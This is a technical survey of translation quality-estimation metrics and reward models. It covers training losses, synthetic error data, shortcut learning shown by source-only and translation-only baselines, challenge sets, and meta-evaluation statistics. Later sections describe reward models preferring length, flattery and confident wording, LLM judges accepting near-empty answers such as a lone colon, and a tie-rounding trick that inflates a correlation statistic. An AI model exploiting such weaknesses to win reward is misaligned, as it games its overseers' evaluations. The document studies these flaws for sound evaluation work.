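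Training MetricX-25 without references lowered its score on individual English–German translations only slightly, from 55.7% to 55.0%.

### Models that mark errors

xCOMET adds error spans to the score. It labels the tokens of a translation as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error, and neighbouring error tokens form a span. The training loss combines squared error for the score with cross-entropy for the labels.

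Error marks can also be turned into a score by a formula. Geng and colleagues use

s = 1 − (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors) / n

where n is the number of words in the translation. Dividing by n stops the penalty from growing with the length of the text.

A language model can write the error list as ordinary text instead of labelling tokens. Juraska and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, called GemSpanEval, to do this. If the model quotes only a wrong comma, a program can't locate the error in a text with several commas. In the English–German annotations from 2024, 21% of the error spans occurred more than once in their texts. GemSpanEval therefore also quotes enough of the neighbouring words to identify the place. It was competitive with xCOMET at finding errors.

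### Prompted language models

GEMBA, which Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann introduced in 2023, prompts a GPT model with the source and the translation to get a score. It needs no ratings or further training. GEMBA-MQM prompts GPT-4 with a few annotated examples to list the errors and their severities, and a fixed rule converts the list into a score. A language model's replies can vary between runs, so GEMBA v2 combines the scores from ten runs.

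One prompt usually has to cover every kind of error, but Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, gave the same model three separate prompts. The accuracy prompt contains the source and the translation. The fluency prompt contains only the translation, so that meaning doesn't affect the judgment of style. The third prompt contains the whole translated document, and the model checks whether names and terms stay consistent. This third prompt changed 10.1% of the scores but did not change the overall ranking of systems. Kim and colleagues had no human judgments yet, so they could not tell whether the changed scores were better.

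### ReMedy: a translation metric trained as a reward model

COMETKiwi and MetricX-25 learn to reproduce absolute ratings. In *ReMedy*, Tan and Monz (2025) instead trained a metric on pairs of translations, as developers usually train reward models. They replaced the next-word prediction layer of a pretrained language model with a linear layer that outputs one number, the reward r. They took their preferences from existing human ratings. Whenever two translations of the same source had different ratings, the one with the higher rating became the preferred translation.

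For a source x, a preferred translation y⁺ and a rejected translation y⁻, the loss is

L_pair = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m), where m = h⁺ − h⁻

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a margin m, the difference between the two human ratings h⁺ and h⁻. If the rewards are 1.2 and 0.4, a margin of 0.5 raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.55, which pushes the model to separate the two translations further. Pairs with almost equal ratings have a margin near zero.

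Trained on the pairwise loss alone, the model produced larger and larger rewards. The loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so nothing keeps their general level in place, and widening a correct gap always lowers the loss a little more. Tan and Monz call this reward explosion. They suggest that translation is especially prone to it because the two candidates often differ only in details, which the model then exaggerates. Their remedy is a penalty on rewards outside the range from −3 to 3:

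L_reg = max(r − 3, 0)² + max(−3 − r, 0)²

L = L_pair + 0.1 × L_reg

After training, they convert each reward to a value between 0 and 1 with σ(r/τ), choosing τ so that the scores spread out evenly. They tested the parts on a 2-billion-parameter model with MQM data from 2022:

| Version | Agreement on systems (%) | Agreement on individual translations (%) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise loss only | 79.6 | 52.2 | 17.18 |
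| With the penalty | 90.9 | 54.9 | 1.33 |
| With the penalty and the margin | 89.8 | 55.2 | 1.93 |
| With the penalty, the margin and conversion to 0–1 | 90.5 | 55.9 | 0.82 |

The penalty accounts for most of the improvement. Raising all scores equally would not change rankings, so the damage probably came from exaggerated gaps between scores, which let a few sentences dominate a system's average. The margin slightly improved results for individual translations but slightly worsened them for systems.

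### Regression against pairwise training

The closest comparison in the study is between two models that both started from XLM-R, with about half a billion parameters. COMET-22, trained by regression, agreed with the MQM ranking on 82.8% of system pairs, and ReMedy agreed on 85.8%. On individual translations, agreement was 54.5% for COMET-22 and 55.4% for ReMedy. A different team built COMET-22, so differences in training data may explain part of the gain.

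The evidence from larger models is mixed. The 9-billion-parameter ReMedy beat the 13-billion-parameter MetricX from 2022 at the system level, 91.2% to 85.0%, but they were almost equal on individual translations (58.9% and 58.8%). On the 2024 ESA data, ReMedy did slightly worse than MetricX and xCOMET, mainly on English–Hindi and English–Icelandic.

Tan and Monz argue that relative labels are more reliable because absolute ratings are so inconsistent. A simple model shows how this could work, and where it stops working. Suppose an annotator's rating of translation i is

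h_i = q_i + b + e_i

where q_i is the true quality, b is the annotator's general leniency, and e_i is a random mistake. If the same annotator rates two translations, the difference is

h_1 − h_2 = (q_1 − q_2) + (e_1 − e_2)

The leniency b cancels because the same annotator gave both ratings. With two annotators, the difference would also contain the gap between their leniencies. Both translations also share a source, so the model can't lower its loss by learning that difficult sentences tend to get low ratings.

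Random mistakes remain, such as an annotator overlooking the wrong day. Standardizing each annotator's ratings also removes differences in leniency, so regression can get part of the same benefit. But Tan and Monz report that in earlier versions of MetricX, standardization improved agreement on individual translations and could reduce agreement on systems.

### The reward-model counterparts

Most of these designs have a close relative among reward models.

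| Translation scorer | Learns from | Output | Counterpart for language model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi, MetricX-25 | ratings, by squared error | one number | scalar reward model trained on ratings |
| ReMedy | pairs, by Bradley–Terry loss with a margin | one number | the usual scalar reward model |
| xCOMET | ratings and error marks | a number and error spans | separate rewards for parts of an answer |
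| GEMBA-MQM | a few examples in the prompt | error list, converted to a score | LLM judge |
| Remedy-R | pairs, by reinforcement learning | written analysis and a number | generative reward model |

Remedy-R, the last in the table, is a language model that learns to write its judgments. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Remedy-R*, give it a source and two translations, A and B. It writes an analysis of accuracy, fluency and completeness, then scores each translation from 0 to 100. The reward for this output is

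reward = r_rank × (1 − βψ)

Here r_rank is 1 if the model's scores put A and B in the same order as the human ratings, and 0 otherwise, so a wrong order gets no reward however close the scores are to the ratings. ψ grows with the distance between the model's scores and the human ratings, and β sets how much that distance affects the reward. Without the second factor, scores of 100 and 99 would get the full reward even if the human ratings were 100 and 0.

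Tan and colleagues needed only about 60,000 pairs from two language pairs, and no error marks, to make the model competitive with leading scalar metrics and GPT-4 judges. The reward depends only on the final scores, so it doesn't require the analysis to be true. Adding a penalty for poor explanations made little difference to the results.

### What an error list adds

A score of 65 might mean one serious mistranslation or several clumsy phrases. A translator fixing the text needs to know which, as does a developer trying to find out why a system does badly. To test whether Remedy-R's analyses help fix translations, Tan and colleagues gave them to language models as instructions for revision. The revised translations were consistently better, even when the originals came from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

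Information about errors can also make the score more accurate. Sindhujan and colleagues collected 5,000 English–Malayalam translations with DA ratings and short remarks from the annotators, such as "Missed some parts". They trained small language models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for predicting the right score and, in some versions, the right types of error. Their best model reached a Spearman correlation of 0.571 with the human ratings (1 means the two rankings are identical), compared with 0.474 for COMETKiwi.

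But this model had the annotators' remarks in its prompt, even during testing. The same annotators had given the ratings, so their remarks contained part of the answer, and a new translation would not come with such remarks. Without such hints, the correlation was only 0.241. The reward for naming error types raised Gemma 3 from 0.550 to 0.571 but lowered the results of the other two models tested.

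Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026), in *CompactQE*, tested small open-weight models without any training on ratings. They prompted the models for a score, a corrected translation, and a list of errors with severities and suggested fixes. The test data were Czech–German, English–Italian and English–Ukrainian translations from WMT's 2025 evaluation. The table gives average agreement with human scores.

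| Scorer | Systems | Individual translations |
|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi (2022) | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| MetricX-25, without references | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 27B, prompted | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B, prompted | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| One human annotator against another | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The small models ranked systems well but individual translations badly, and their error lists were poor. F1 for error spans, which measures overlap with the human marks, was 6–11% for Gemma 3 and 8–18% for Gemini, compared with 30–37% for two human annotators. Qwen listed 44,099 errors in the Czech–German translations. A simple filter removed half of them because the quoted words did not occur in the translation or the error was a duplicate.

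CompactQE also prompts the model to give the score before it lists the errors. A language model writes from left to right, so the errors it lists can't influence the score. ESA annotators mark the errors first and then give the score.

Even when a strong model lists errors before scoring, the list may do little to improve the score's accuracy. TransRubric, a judge described in *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), identifies errors by type and severity and outputs a score from 0 to 100. Its average agreement with people on WMT's 2026 data was 0.832, compared with 0.830 for an official entry that used the same Gemini model. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) tried six kinds of prompt and settled on one that asks only for a score, without errors or justification, because it was cheap and did as well as the alternatives. For reward models, this suggests asking for an error list when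 someone will use it, and testing separately whether it improves the score.

### Scarce labels and synthetic data

Most language pairs have no professional error annotations, so researchers take human reference translations, which are far easier to find, introduce errors into them and train on the result. This risks distribution shift, a systematic difference between the training data and the translations that the model will later score. Geng and colleagues describe this problem in two earlier methods. One replaced random stretches of a reference with words sampled from a translation model, which produced unnatural sentences. The other asked GPT-4 to write errors, which produced fluent sentences with mistakes that a good translation system would seldom make.

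Their own method, DCSQE, uses two translation models, a Generator and an Annotator:

1. The Generator translates a source that already has a reference. It keeps a word of the reference whenever it considers that word probable enough. Most of the output therefore matches the reference, and the rest contains the kinds of mistake that a translation model naturally makes.
2. An alignment program marks the words that match the reference as correct.
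3. The Annotator checks the remaining words. If it gives a word a high probability, the word counts as correct after all. The lower the probability, the more severe the error label.
4. A grammatical rule extends the marked words to the shortest complete phrase, because people usually mark whole phrases.

In one example, a man decides to "take some actions without anyone's consent" in the reference, but to "take some action with his consent" in the synthetic translation. The third step marks "action with his", and the fourth extends the mark to the whole phrase.

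The Annotator must be a different model from the Generator. Geng and colleagues trained a medium model on 5 million sentence pairs and a large one on 20 million, and tried them in both roles for English–German. They then trained a QE model on each set of synthetic data, with no human ratings:

| Generator | Annotator | Error rate in the labels | Spearman correlation of the QE model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
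| Medium | Medium | 1.6% | 0.26 |
| Large | Large | 0.1% | 0.29 |
| Medium | Large | 19.2% | 0.36 |

A translation model chooses words to which it assigns high probability, so it finds almost no errors when it checks its own translations by probability. Using the large model as the Generator didn't help either, because its translations contained too few errors to learn from. Removing the phrase rule lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.31, and removing the Annotator as well lowered it to 0.11.

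Training DCSQE on human ratings after the synthetic data raised its correlation for English–German to 0.43, compared with 0.40 for a COMETKiwi model with seven times as many parameters. For Chinese–English, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.40. The synthetic data therefore supplemented the human ratings but did not replace them. DCSQE had no human ratings to train on for Hebrew–English, but it still reached 0.56, slightly above COMETKiwi's 0.55.

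Geng and colleagues suggest that their findings could help with synthetic data for other reward models, though they tested only translation. The findings apply most directly to developers who use one language model both to write answers and to label them, since the labels may be far too lenient. These developers could easily use a second model as the labeler, as DCSQE does. But DCSQE's Annotator also had the advantage of training on the correct translations of the same sentences, and an open-ended prompt has no single correct answer to learn from.

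## Shortcuts that scoring models learn

A QE model should compare a translation with its source, but it is trained only to predict human ratings, and it can often guess these fairly well from just one of the two texts. Long sentences full of names are hard to translate, so their translations tend to get lower ratings. Clumsy grammar usually means a poor translation, whatever the source was. A model that has learned only these patterns will agree with human ratings fairly often, but it will miss a mistranslation that reads fluently, such as "Tuesday" for the Italian "giovedì" (Thursday).

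### Agreement without comparison

Suppose a scorer sees only the source s. If it learns by minimising squared error, its best prediction is the average rating h of translations of such a source:

M(s) = E[h | s]

In this invented example, an easy source and a hard one have two translations each:

| Source | Translation | Human rating | Source-only score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 95 | 90 |
| Easy | B | 85 | 90 |
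| Hard | C | 60 | 55 |
| Hard | D | 50 | 55 |

Across all four translations, the scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with the ratings, although the scorer was given none of the translations. The correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two sources. The scores don't help choose between A and B, or between C and D.

### Scorers with one input withheld

In 2019, an ensemble of pretrained multilingual language models dominated WMT's QE task. Sun, Guzman and Specia (2020), in *Are We Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?*, argued that faults in the data exaggerated this success. Most translations had good scores, which left few bad ones to learn from. The labels also correlated with statistical artifacts in the data, and models could do well when given only the source or only the translation. They concluded that QE models might capture the fluency of a translation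 and the complexity of its source, but could not effectively model adequacy, which depends on comparing the two.

*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of check into a set of baselines called sentinel metrics. One sentinel takes only the source as input, another only the translation and a third only the reference. All three use the XLM-R encoder with a small network on top and are trained with squared error, first on DA ratings and then on MQM scores, much as ordinary metrics are. If a sentinel ranks high in an evaluation, other metrics could rank high there without comparing the translation with the source or reference.

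The researchers added the sentinels to WMT's 2023 results. The table shows some of the ranks for Chinese–English, where metrics with no significant difference share a rank. One column bases the ranks on correlation across all translations at once, and the other on correlation among translations of the same source, averaged over sources.

| Metric | Rank, all translations together | Rank, same source only |
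|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-Ensemble | 1 | 2 |
| MetricX-23-QE | 1 | 4 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 3 | 11 |
| Source-only sentinel | 4 | 14 (last) |
| GEMBA-MQM | 7 | 1 |
| COMETKiwi | 7 | 3 |
| COMET | 9 | 4 |
| BLEU | 19 | 11 |

The source-only sentinel beat GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to list errors, when all translations were compared together. GEMBA-MQM rose to joint first place when translations were compared only with others of the same source. Perrella and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4 had not been fine-tuned on ratings, so it had less opportunity to learn which kinds of source tend to get low ratings.

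The leading trained metrics may have learned to predict quality from the source text. Scores from xCOMET-Ensemble had a correlation of 0.75 with those of the source-only sentinel, a model that never sees the translation, and only 0.65 with human scores. For MetricX-23-QE, the figures were 0.71 and 0.65. Some of this overlap is legitimate, because difficult sources do get worse translations. The metrics also share training data, a loss function and much of their design with the sentinel, which makes similar scores more likely. Even so, it is a bad sign that both metrics agree more with the sentinel than with people.

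Length is one likely shortcut. xCOMET-Ensemble almost never gave a score above 0.9 to a translation longer than 400 characters, although annotators rated many such translations as perfect or nearly so. Longer translations do contain more errors on average, so ordinary test data will seldom expose this bias. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026), a language model trained to write text that a sentinel would score as difficult soon produced single, very long sentences, which hints at a similar shortcut.

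### Why a source-only scorer can predict only ties

A source-only scorer gives every translation of a source the same score, so it always predicts a tie. The segment-level statistic that WMT used in 2025 compares pairs of translations of the same source. It counts a pair as correct if the metric's ranking of the two translations matches the annotators' ranking, including ties. A source-only scorer can therefore be correct only on pairs that the annotators also tied.

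In the 2025 evaluation by Lavie and colleagues, the source-only sentinel scored an average of 0.193 on the 14 language pairs with references and 0.333 on the two without. These figures are roughly the share of tied pairs. Its system-level agreement was 0.509, close to chance, because it gives every system the same average. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) shows the same effect with data from 2024. The source-only and reference-only sentinels got identical results on three of four statistics (0.000, 0.429 and 0.000), although they read texts in different languages.

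Comparing translations of the same source does not disable the translation-only sentinel, because it can still notice that one is less fluent. These are its 2025 results for the language pairs with references:

| Scorer | Input | Systems | Individual translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | translation and reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| MetricX-25, without references | source and translation | 0.681 | 0.524 |
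| Translation-only sentinel | translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | source and translation | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| COMETKiwi22 | source and translation | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Source-only sentinel | source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

On individual translations, the translation-only sentinel scored higher than 26 of the 44 other auto-raters with full results, including all 12 general language models that the organisers prompted as judges. Lavie and colleagues write that the sentinels rank low throughout, as they should, which is true of the source-only sentinel but not of this one.

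This doesn't prove that COMETKiwi22 ignores the source. The sentinel was trained on MQM scores and more recent ratings, and the 2025 test used long paragraphs, which may have affected the two models differently. Still, COMETKiwi22 had the source and gained no visible advantage from it. *Hy-MT3* reports that newer evaluators built on large language models all clearly outperformed COMET-22 and xCOMET on WMT's 2026 data. That result doesn't show how much their scores depend on the source, so comparing them with a translation-only scorer is still useful.

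### Challenge sets

Sentinels can show that an evaluation rewards shortcuts, but not which errors a particular metric misses. To find those errors, researchers build challenge sets, which are collections of translations with planted errors. WMT runs a challenge set subtask in three rounds. "Breakers" submit the test examples, metric developers score them without knowing what the examples test, and the breakers analyse the scores. WMT kept the subtask in 2026.

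CoDrift, one of the sets that Lavie and colleagues describe, tests for fluent but irrelevant text. Its 3,326 items include translations that start faithfully and then drift into content that isn't in the source. Its creators used language models to write the continuations, varying their length and closeness to the topic. COMETKiwi, MetricX and ReMedy often gave such translations high scores. ReMedy was trained on pairs of translations, so that kind of training doesn't prevent the problem by itself.

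COMET is known to be weak at detecting wrong numbers and names. Chantal Amrhein and Rico Sennrich discovered this in 2022 by using the metric to choose translations and examining its choices. Such errors change only a few characters and leave the sentence fluent, so a scorer that relies on fluency is likely to miss them.

In *MSLC25*, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) tested metrics on six versions of a Japanese–Chinese translation system saved during its training, ranging from one that produced repetitive nonsense to one of middling quality. COMETKiwi, MetricX-25 and UvA-MT had trouble ranking the worst versions. UvA-MT gave the nonsense scores close to those of the good systems that teams had submitted to WMT. This may be because its score is the average probability that a language model assigns to the words of the translation, and repetition is easy to predict. Such a metric could be an unreliable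 reward early in training, when outputs are still poor.

The same researchers paired an empty source with each of 40 texts, from single punctuation marks to whole documents. The translation of an empty source should also be empty, and a prompted metric called mr7.2.1 gave all 40 texts a zero. But UvA-MT and Polycand-2 gave higher scores to longer texts, and some of those scores were near the middle of the range for real translations.

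GAMBIT+ tests for gender bias using pairs of translations that differ only in the gender of a person with a given occupation. The source doesn't specify the gender, so both versions should get the same score. Lavie and colleagues report results for 33 language pairs. Every auto-rater in the analysis showed a statistically significant difference between the two versions. The average normalized gap was over 100% for UvA-MT and over 70% for rankedCOMET, but less than 4% for the Polycand and Polyic metrics. Most auto-raters favored the masculine version overall but often favored the feminine one for jobs such as nursing and cleaning. The auto-raters appear to have learned which sentences are usual, a shortcut unrelated to fluency.

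### Catastrophic translations

Planted errors may be unlike the ones that translation systems really make, but in 2025 several systems made serious errors of their own by translating into the wrong language, dialect or script. They produced Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. An automatic filter meant to keep weak systems out of the human evaluation let these systems through.

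Lavie and colleagues defined a catastrophic translation as one that the first annotator gave an ESA score below 10. They tested whether each auto-rater's scores, and the second annotator's, could detect these translations, using the cutoff that gave each set of scores the best F1. F1 combines the share of catastrophic translations that were flagged with the share of flags that were correct.

| Scorer | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Estonian | Icelandic | Russian |
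|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 98% | 78% | 86% | 24% | 46% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% | 23% | 54% | 15% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% | 19% | 49% | 16% |
| COMETKiwi22 | 84% | 58% | 55% | 14% | 41% | 13% |
| MetricX-25, without references | 77% | 45% | 51% | 17% | 45% | 13% |
| Translation-only sentinel | 80% | 54% | 32% | 13% | 41% | 11% |
| Source-only sentinel | 76% | 18% | 8% | 14% | 26% | 13% |

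The 76% for the source-only sentinel on Egyptian Arabic looks impressive until one considers a scorer that simply flags everything. If a share p of the translations is catastrophic, such a scorer has

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

which is 0.76 when p is about 0.61. Many auto-raters got exactly 76%, so most likely around 60% of these translations were catastrophic and the score reflects no skill at all. Measured from that floor, Claude 4 at 77% detected almost nothing, while the second annotator was nearly perfect.

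The Serbian results are more informative because the floor there is below 10%. A reader can spot the wrong script without reading the source, but only if they know which script the client wanted. COMETKiwi22 receives the source and the translation, neither of which identifies that script. The general language models did better, probably partly because a prompt can include the target language. For Estonian, Icelandic and Russian, where wrong language or script was not the main problem, the second annotator did only slightly better than the best auto-raters, or did worse. Humans also disagree about which ordinary bad translations deserve less than 10 points.

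### Length, style and confidence in reward models

For reward models, an even simpler equivalent of the sentinel is a reward that depends only on the length of the answer. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained language models with such a reward in *A Long Way to Go* and reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had brought over supervised fine-tuning. Some preference for longer answers is reasonable because they are often better, but much of a reward model's apparent success can come from learning little besides that preference.

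*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. It tested reward models on pairs of answers written so that one had more of a given feature, and the models chose that one in over 60% of cases. On average, the features had a slightly negative correlation with being chosen in human preference data (−0.12), but a positive correlation with being chosen by a strong reward model (0.36). The model therefore preferred features that people, on average, mildly disliked, so it was doing more than copying a bias in human labels.

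*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can choose a correct answer over a wrong one with a more attractive style. The best models did so only 46.6% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. Translation quality estimation models make a similar mistake when they give a high score to a fluent translation that names the wrong day.

Confident wording has a similar effect. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models favored answers that stated high confidence, whatever their quality. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* that LLM judges mark down expressions of uncertainty. Hosking and colleagues had already seen crowd workers miss errors in assertive answers, so this bias may well come from the human labels.

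The order of the answers affects only judges that compare two at once. Scalar reward models and most QE models avoid this position bias because they score one output at a time. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 15 LLM judges on more than 150,000 comparisons and found that the bias was not due to chance. It depended strongly on the difference in quality between the answers and was worst when they were close. A developer can detect it by running each comparison in both orders.

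### Scorers that ignore the prompt

The closest parallel to a quality estimation model ignoring the source is a reward model ignoring the prompt. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the problem statement from the input of reward models for reasoning tasks. This hardly changed the scores, whereas altering numbers in the solution or breaking up its steps changed them much more. The scores seemed to depend much more on whether a solution was coherent than on whether it solved the problem.

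Like translation metrics, LLM judges can fail on near-empty answers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges questions and candidate answers that contained no solution, such as a single colon or an opening like "Thought process:". The judges often accepted these as correct, even though they were also given the correct answers.

### Tests that carry over

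Developers can easily copy the translation-only sentinel by training a second reward model on the same comparisons with the prompts removed, then testing both models on new pairs. If the full model chose the preferred answer 75% of the time and the answer-only model 72%, the prompt would be adding only three percentage points. In the example of the declined wedding invitation, both models could learn to prefer the warm message. But if the prompt asked for a refusal in six words or fewer, "Can't make it. Have fun." should win, and a model would need the prompt to choose it reliably.

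An answer-only baseline can score well for legitimate reasons. Most of the prompt can be inferred from the warm message, and a false claim about history is false whatever the question was. Pairing a good answer with an unrelated prompt helps the developer distinguish these cases from shortcuts, because the score should then drop sharply. Juraska and colleagues did something similar when they trained MetricX-25 on fluent translations of the wrong source. CoDrift suggests a harder version, in which the answer begins on topic and then goes off topic.

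A prompt-only baseline is useful for reward models trained on absolute ratings but not for those trained on pairs of answers, because both answers in a pair share a prompt and would get the same score.

Training reward models on pairs of answers does not remove the length shortcut. Translations of one sentence usually have similar lengths, so comparing them largely controls for length, but two answers to one prompt can differ in length by a factor of ten. Reward models therefore also need to be compared with a baseline that always chooses the longer answer, which takes almost no compute.

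Challenge sets for translation quality estimation can be adapted to reward models by changing the errors they contain. A version of GAMBIT+ for reward models would use pairs of answers that differ only in something irrelevant, such as formatting or a confident tone. The tests with empty strings need no change. The test on catastrophic outputs would use answers in the wrong language or format, and the scorer's input would include the instruction they violate. Reports of F1 on such a test should also give the F1 from flagging every answer.

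## How agreement with human judges is measured

Meta-evaluation measures how well an automatic scorer agrees with human judges. Researchers run the scorer on translations that people have already rated, then use a statistic to compare its scores with the human ratings. The choice of statistic can change a scorer's rank. The source-only sentinel, which scores without using the translation, ranked fourth or last on the same 2023 scores depending on how researchers calculated the correlation.

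### Pearson, Kendall and pairwise accuracy

Suppose human judges and two metrics, P and Q, have scored five systems:

| System | Human score | Metric P | Metric Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 70 | 90 |
| B | 82 | 72 | 70 |
| C | 80 | 71 | 60 |
| D | 78 | 73 | 55 |
| E | 40 | 30 | 54 |

Pearson's r measures how close the points are to a straight line when the metric's scores m are plotted against the human scores h:

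r = Σ(h_i − h̄)(m_i − m̄) / √(Σ(h_i − h̄)² × Σ(m_i − m̄)²)

Here h̄ and m̄ are the averages. Kendall's τ ignores distances and looks only at order. It goes through every pair of systems and counts the concordant pairs C, which the metric and the judges put in the same order, and the discordant pairs D, which they put in opposite orders. Pairwise accuracy is the share of concordant pairs. If there are no ties,

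τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

pairwise accuracy = C / (C + D)

so τ is simply twice the accuracy minus 1. Five systems make ten pairs. Metric Q orders all ten correctly. Metric P is right about the four pairs that include E and about B and C, and wrong about the other five.

| Statistic | Metric P | Metric Q |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, all systems | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Kendall, all systems | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise accuracy, all systems | 50% | 100% |
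| Pearson, without E | −0.80 | 0.96 |

P's Pearson correlation with the human scores is nearly perfect because P scores system E far below the rest. But P ranks the four good systems almost in reverse order, and a developer usually chooses among good systems.

### Outlier systems

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found this effect in WMT's 2019 results. For English–German, two of the 22 systems were much worse than the others, and leaving them out changed the Pearson correlations considerably:

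| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2 compares the translation with the source instead of a reference. Its correlation of 0.92 with human judgment came from giving the worst system a low score, and there was no correlation among the other 20 systems. Outliers also hid most of the gap between BLEU and YiSi-1.

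To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues use the median of the human scores s and the median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|)

z = (s − median(s)) / MAD

This method removes systems with z above 2.5 or below −2.5. In the example above, the median is 80 and the MAD is about 3, so system E has a z of −13.5 and is removed. The ordinary method, which uses the mean and standard deviation, would have kept E, because E's own score increases the standard deviation so much that E is only about two standard deviations below the mean.

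Removing outliers can also hide a real fault. For English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one bad system, and its correlation with human scores was −0.77. Without that system, the correlation was 0.13, which does not suggest a serious fault. It is therefore best to report both figures.

Correlations over a few similar systems are unreliable too. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with human judgments was 1 over the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 over those ranked first to fourth. Mathur and colleagues found the same instability among weak systems and concluded that there were too few systems to tell whether metrics fail on the strongest ones, as earlier results had suggested.

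### Soft pairwise accuracy

WMT used pairwise accuracy to compare metrics at the system level from 2021 to 2023. An outlier system has limited influence on this measure because it affects only the pairs that include it. But pairwise accuracy gives every pair the same weight. If two systems are equally good, the human ranking is close to random, yet a metric still loses a full point for disagreeing with it.

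Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which Thompson and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, also considers how certain each ranking is. For each pair of systems, a permutation test randomly swaps the two systems' scores on individual segments many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffled results in which the first system leads by at least as much as it really did. A p-value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, 0.5 means no difference, and near 1 means that the second is clearly better. The test runs once on the human scores and once on the metric's, and SPA is the average over all pairs of

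1 − |p_human − p_metric|

Here is an example with three systems:

| Pair | p_human | p_metric | Pairwise accuracy | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| A and C | 0.02 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.72 |
| B and C | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Average | | | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The metric ranks A and B in the wrong order, but the penalty is small because neither the human judgments nor the metric's scores show a clear difference between them. The penalty is larger for A and C, even though the metric ranks them correctly, because its scores don't reflect a difference that is clear to people.

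Thompson and colleagues report that SPA gives more stable results than pairwise accuracy when there are fewer systems or annotations. It also distinguishes between more metrics. In the 2025 evaluation, Lavie and colleagues calculated both statistics and got similar values, but SPA divided the auto-raters into 20 significantly different groups and pairwise accuracy into only 10.

SPA also has weaknesses. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) call it a heuristic in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, because a p-value doesn't measure the size of a difference. The p-value also depends on the number of segments, so with enough of them, even a trivial difference gets a p-value near 0. And SPA averages segment scores to get a system's score, which is not how a system's BLEU score is normally calculated.

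### Ties between translations

Two systems rarely have the same average MQM score, but two translations of one sentence often have the same score. This is because penalties are mostly small whole numbers and good systems produce many translations with no errors. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) reports that in WMT's 2022 English–German data, annotators gave equal scores to 53% of pairs of translations of the same source. In 40% of all pairs, both translations had no errors.

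Ties add three kinds of pair to C and D: T_h for those tied only in the human scores, T_m for those tied only in the metric's scores, and T_hm for those tied in both. WMT changed its treatment of ties several times. To show what went wrong, Deutsch and colleagues use six translations with human penalties of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Metric R predicts 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and Metric S predicts 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

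The six translations make 15 pairs, and the annotators judged six of those pairs to be ties. R predicts all six ties and orders eight of the other nine pairs correctly. S orders all nine correctly but predicts none of the ties.

| Used at WMT | Formula | Metric R | Metric S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | (C − D − T_m) / (C + D + T_m) | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 2013 | (C − D) / (C + D) | 0.78 | 1.00 |
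| 2014–2016 | (C − D) / (C + D + T_m) | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 2021–2022 | (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Proposed by Deutsch and colleagues | (C + T_hm) / (C + D + T_h + T_m + T_hm) | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The three oldest formulas give S a perfect score even though it scores four flawless translations differently. The last formula, pairwise accuracy, also counts a predicted tie as correct when the human scores are tied. By this measure, R gets 14 of 15 pairs right and S gets 9.

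The 2021–2022 formula, τ_b, also had a loophole. If a metric gives every translation of a source the same score, τ_b requires dividing by zero, so WMT left such sources out of the average. A metric could therefore raise its result by giving tied scores on sources where it would otherwise rank translations poorly. Deutsch and colleagues rounded MetricX's scores into a few broad bands to create such ties, and its correlation rose by a large margin.

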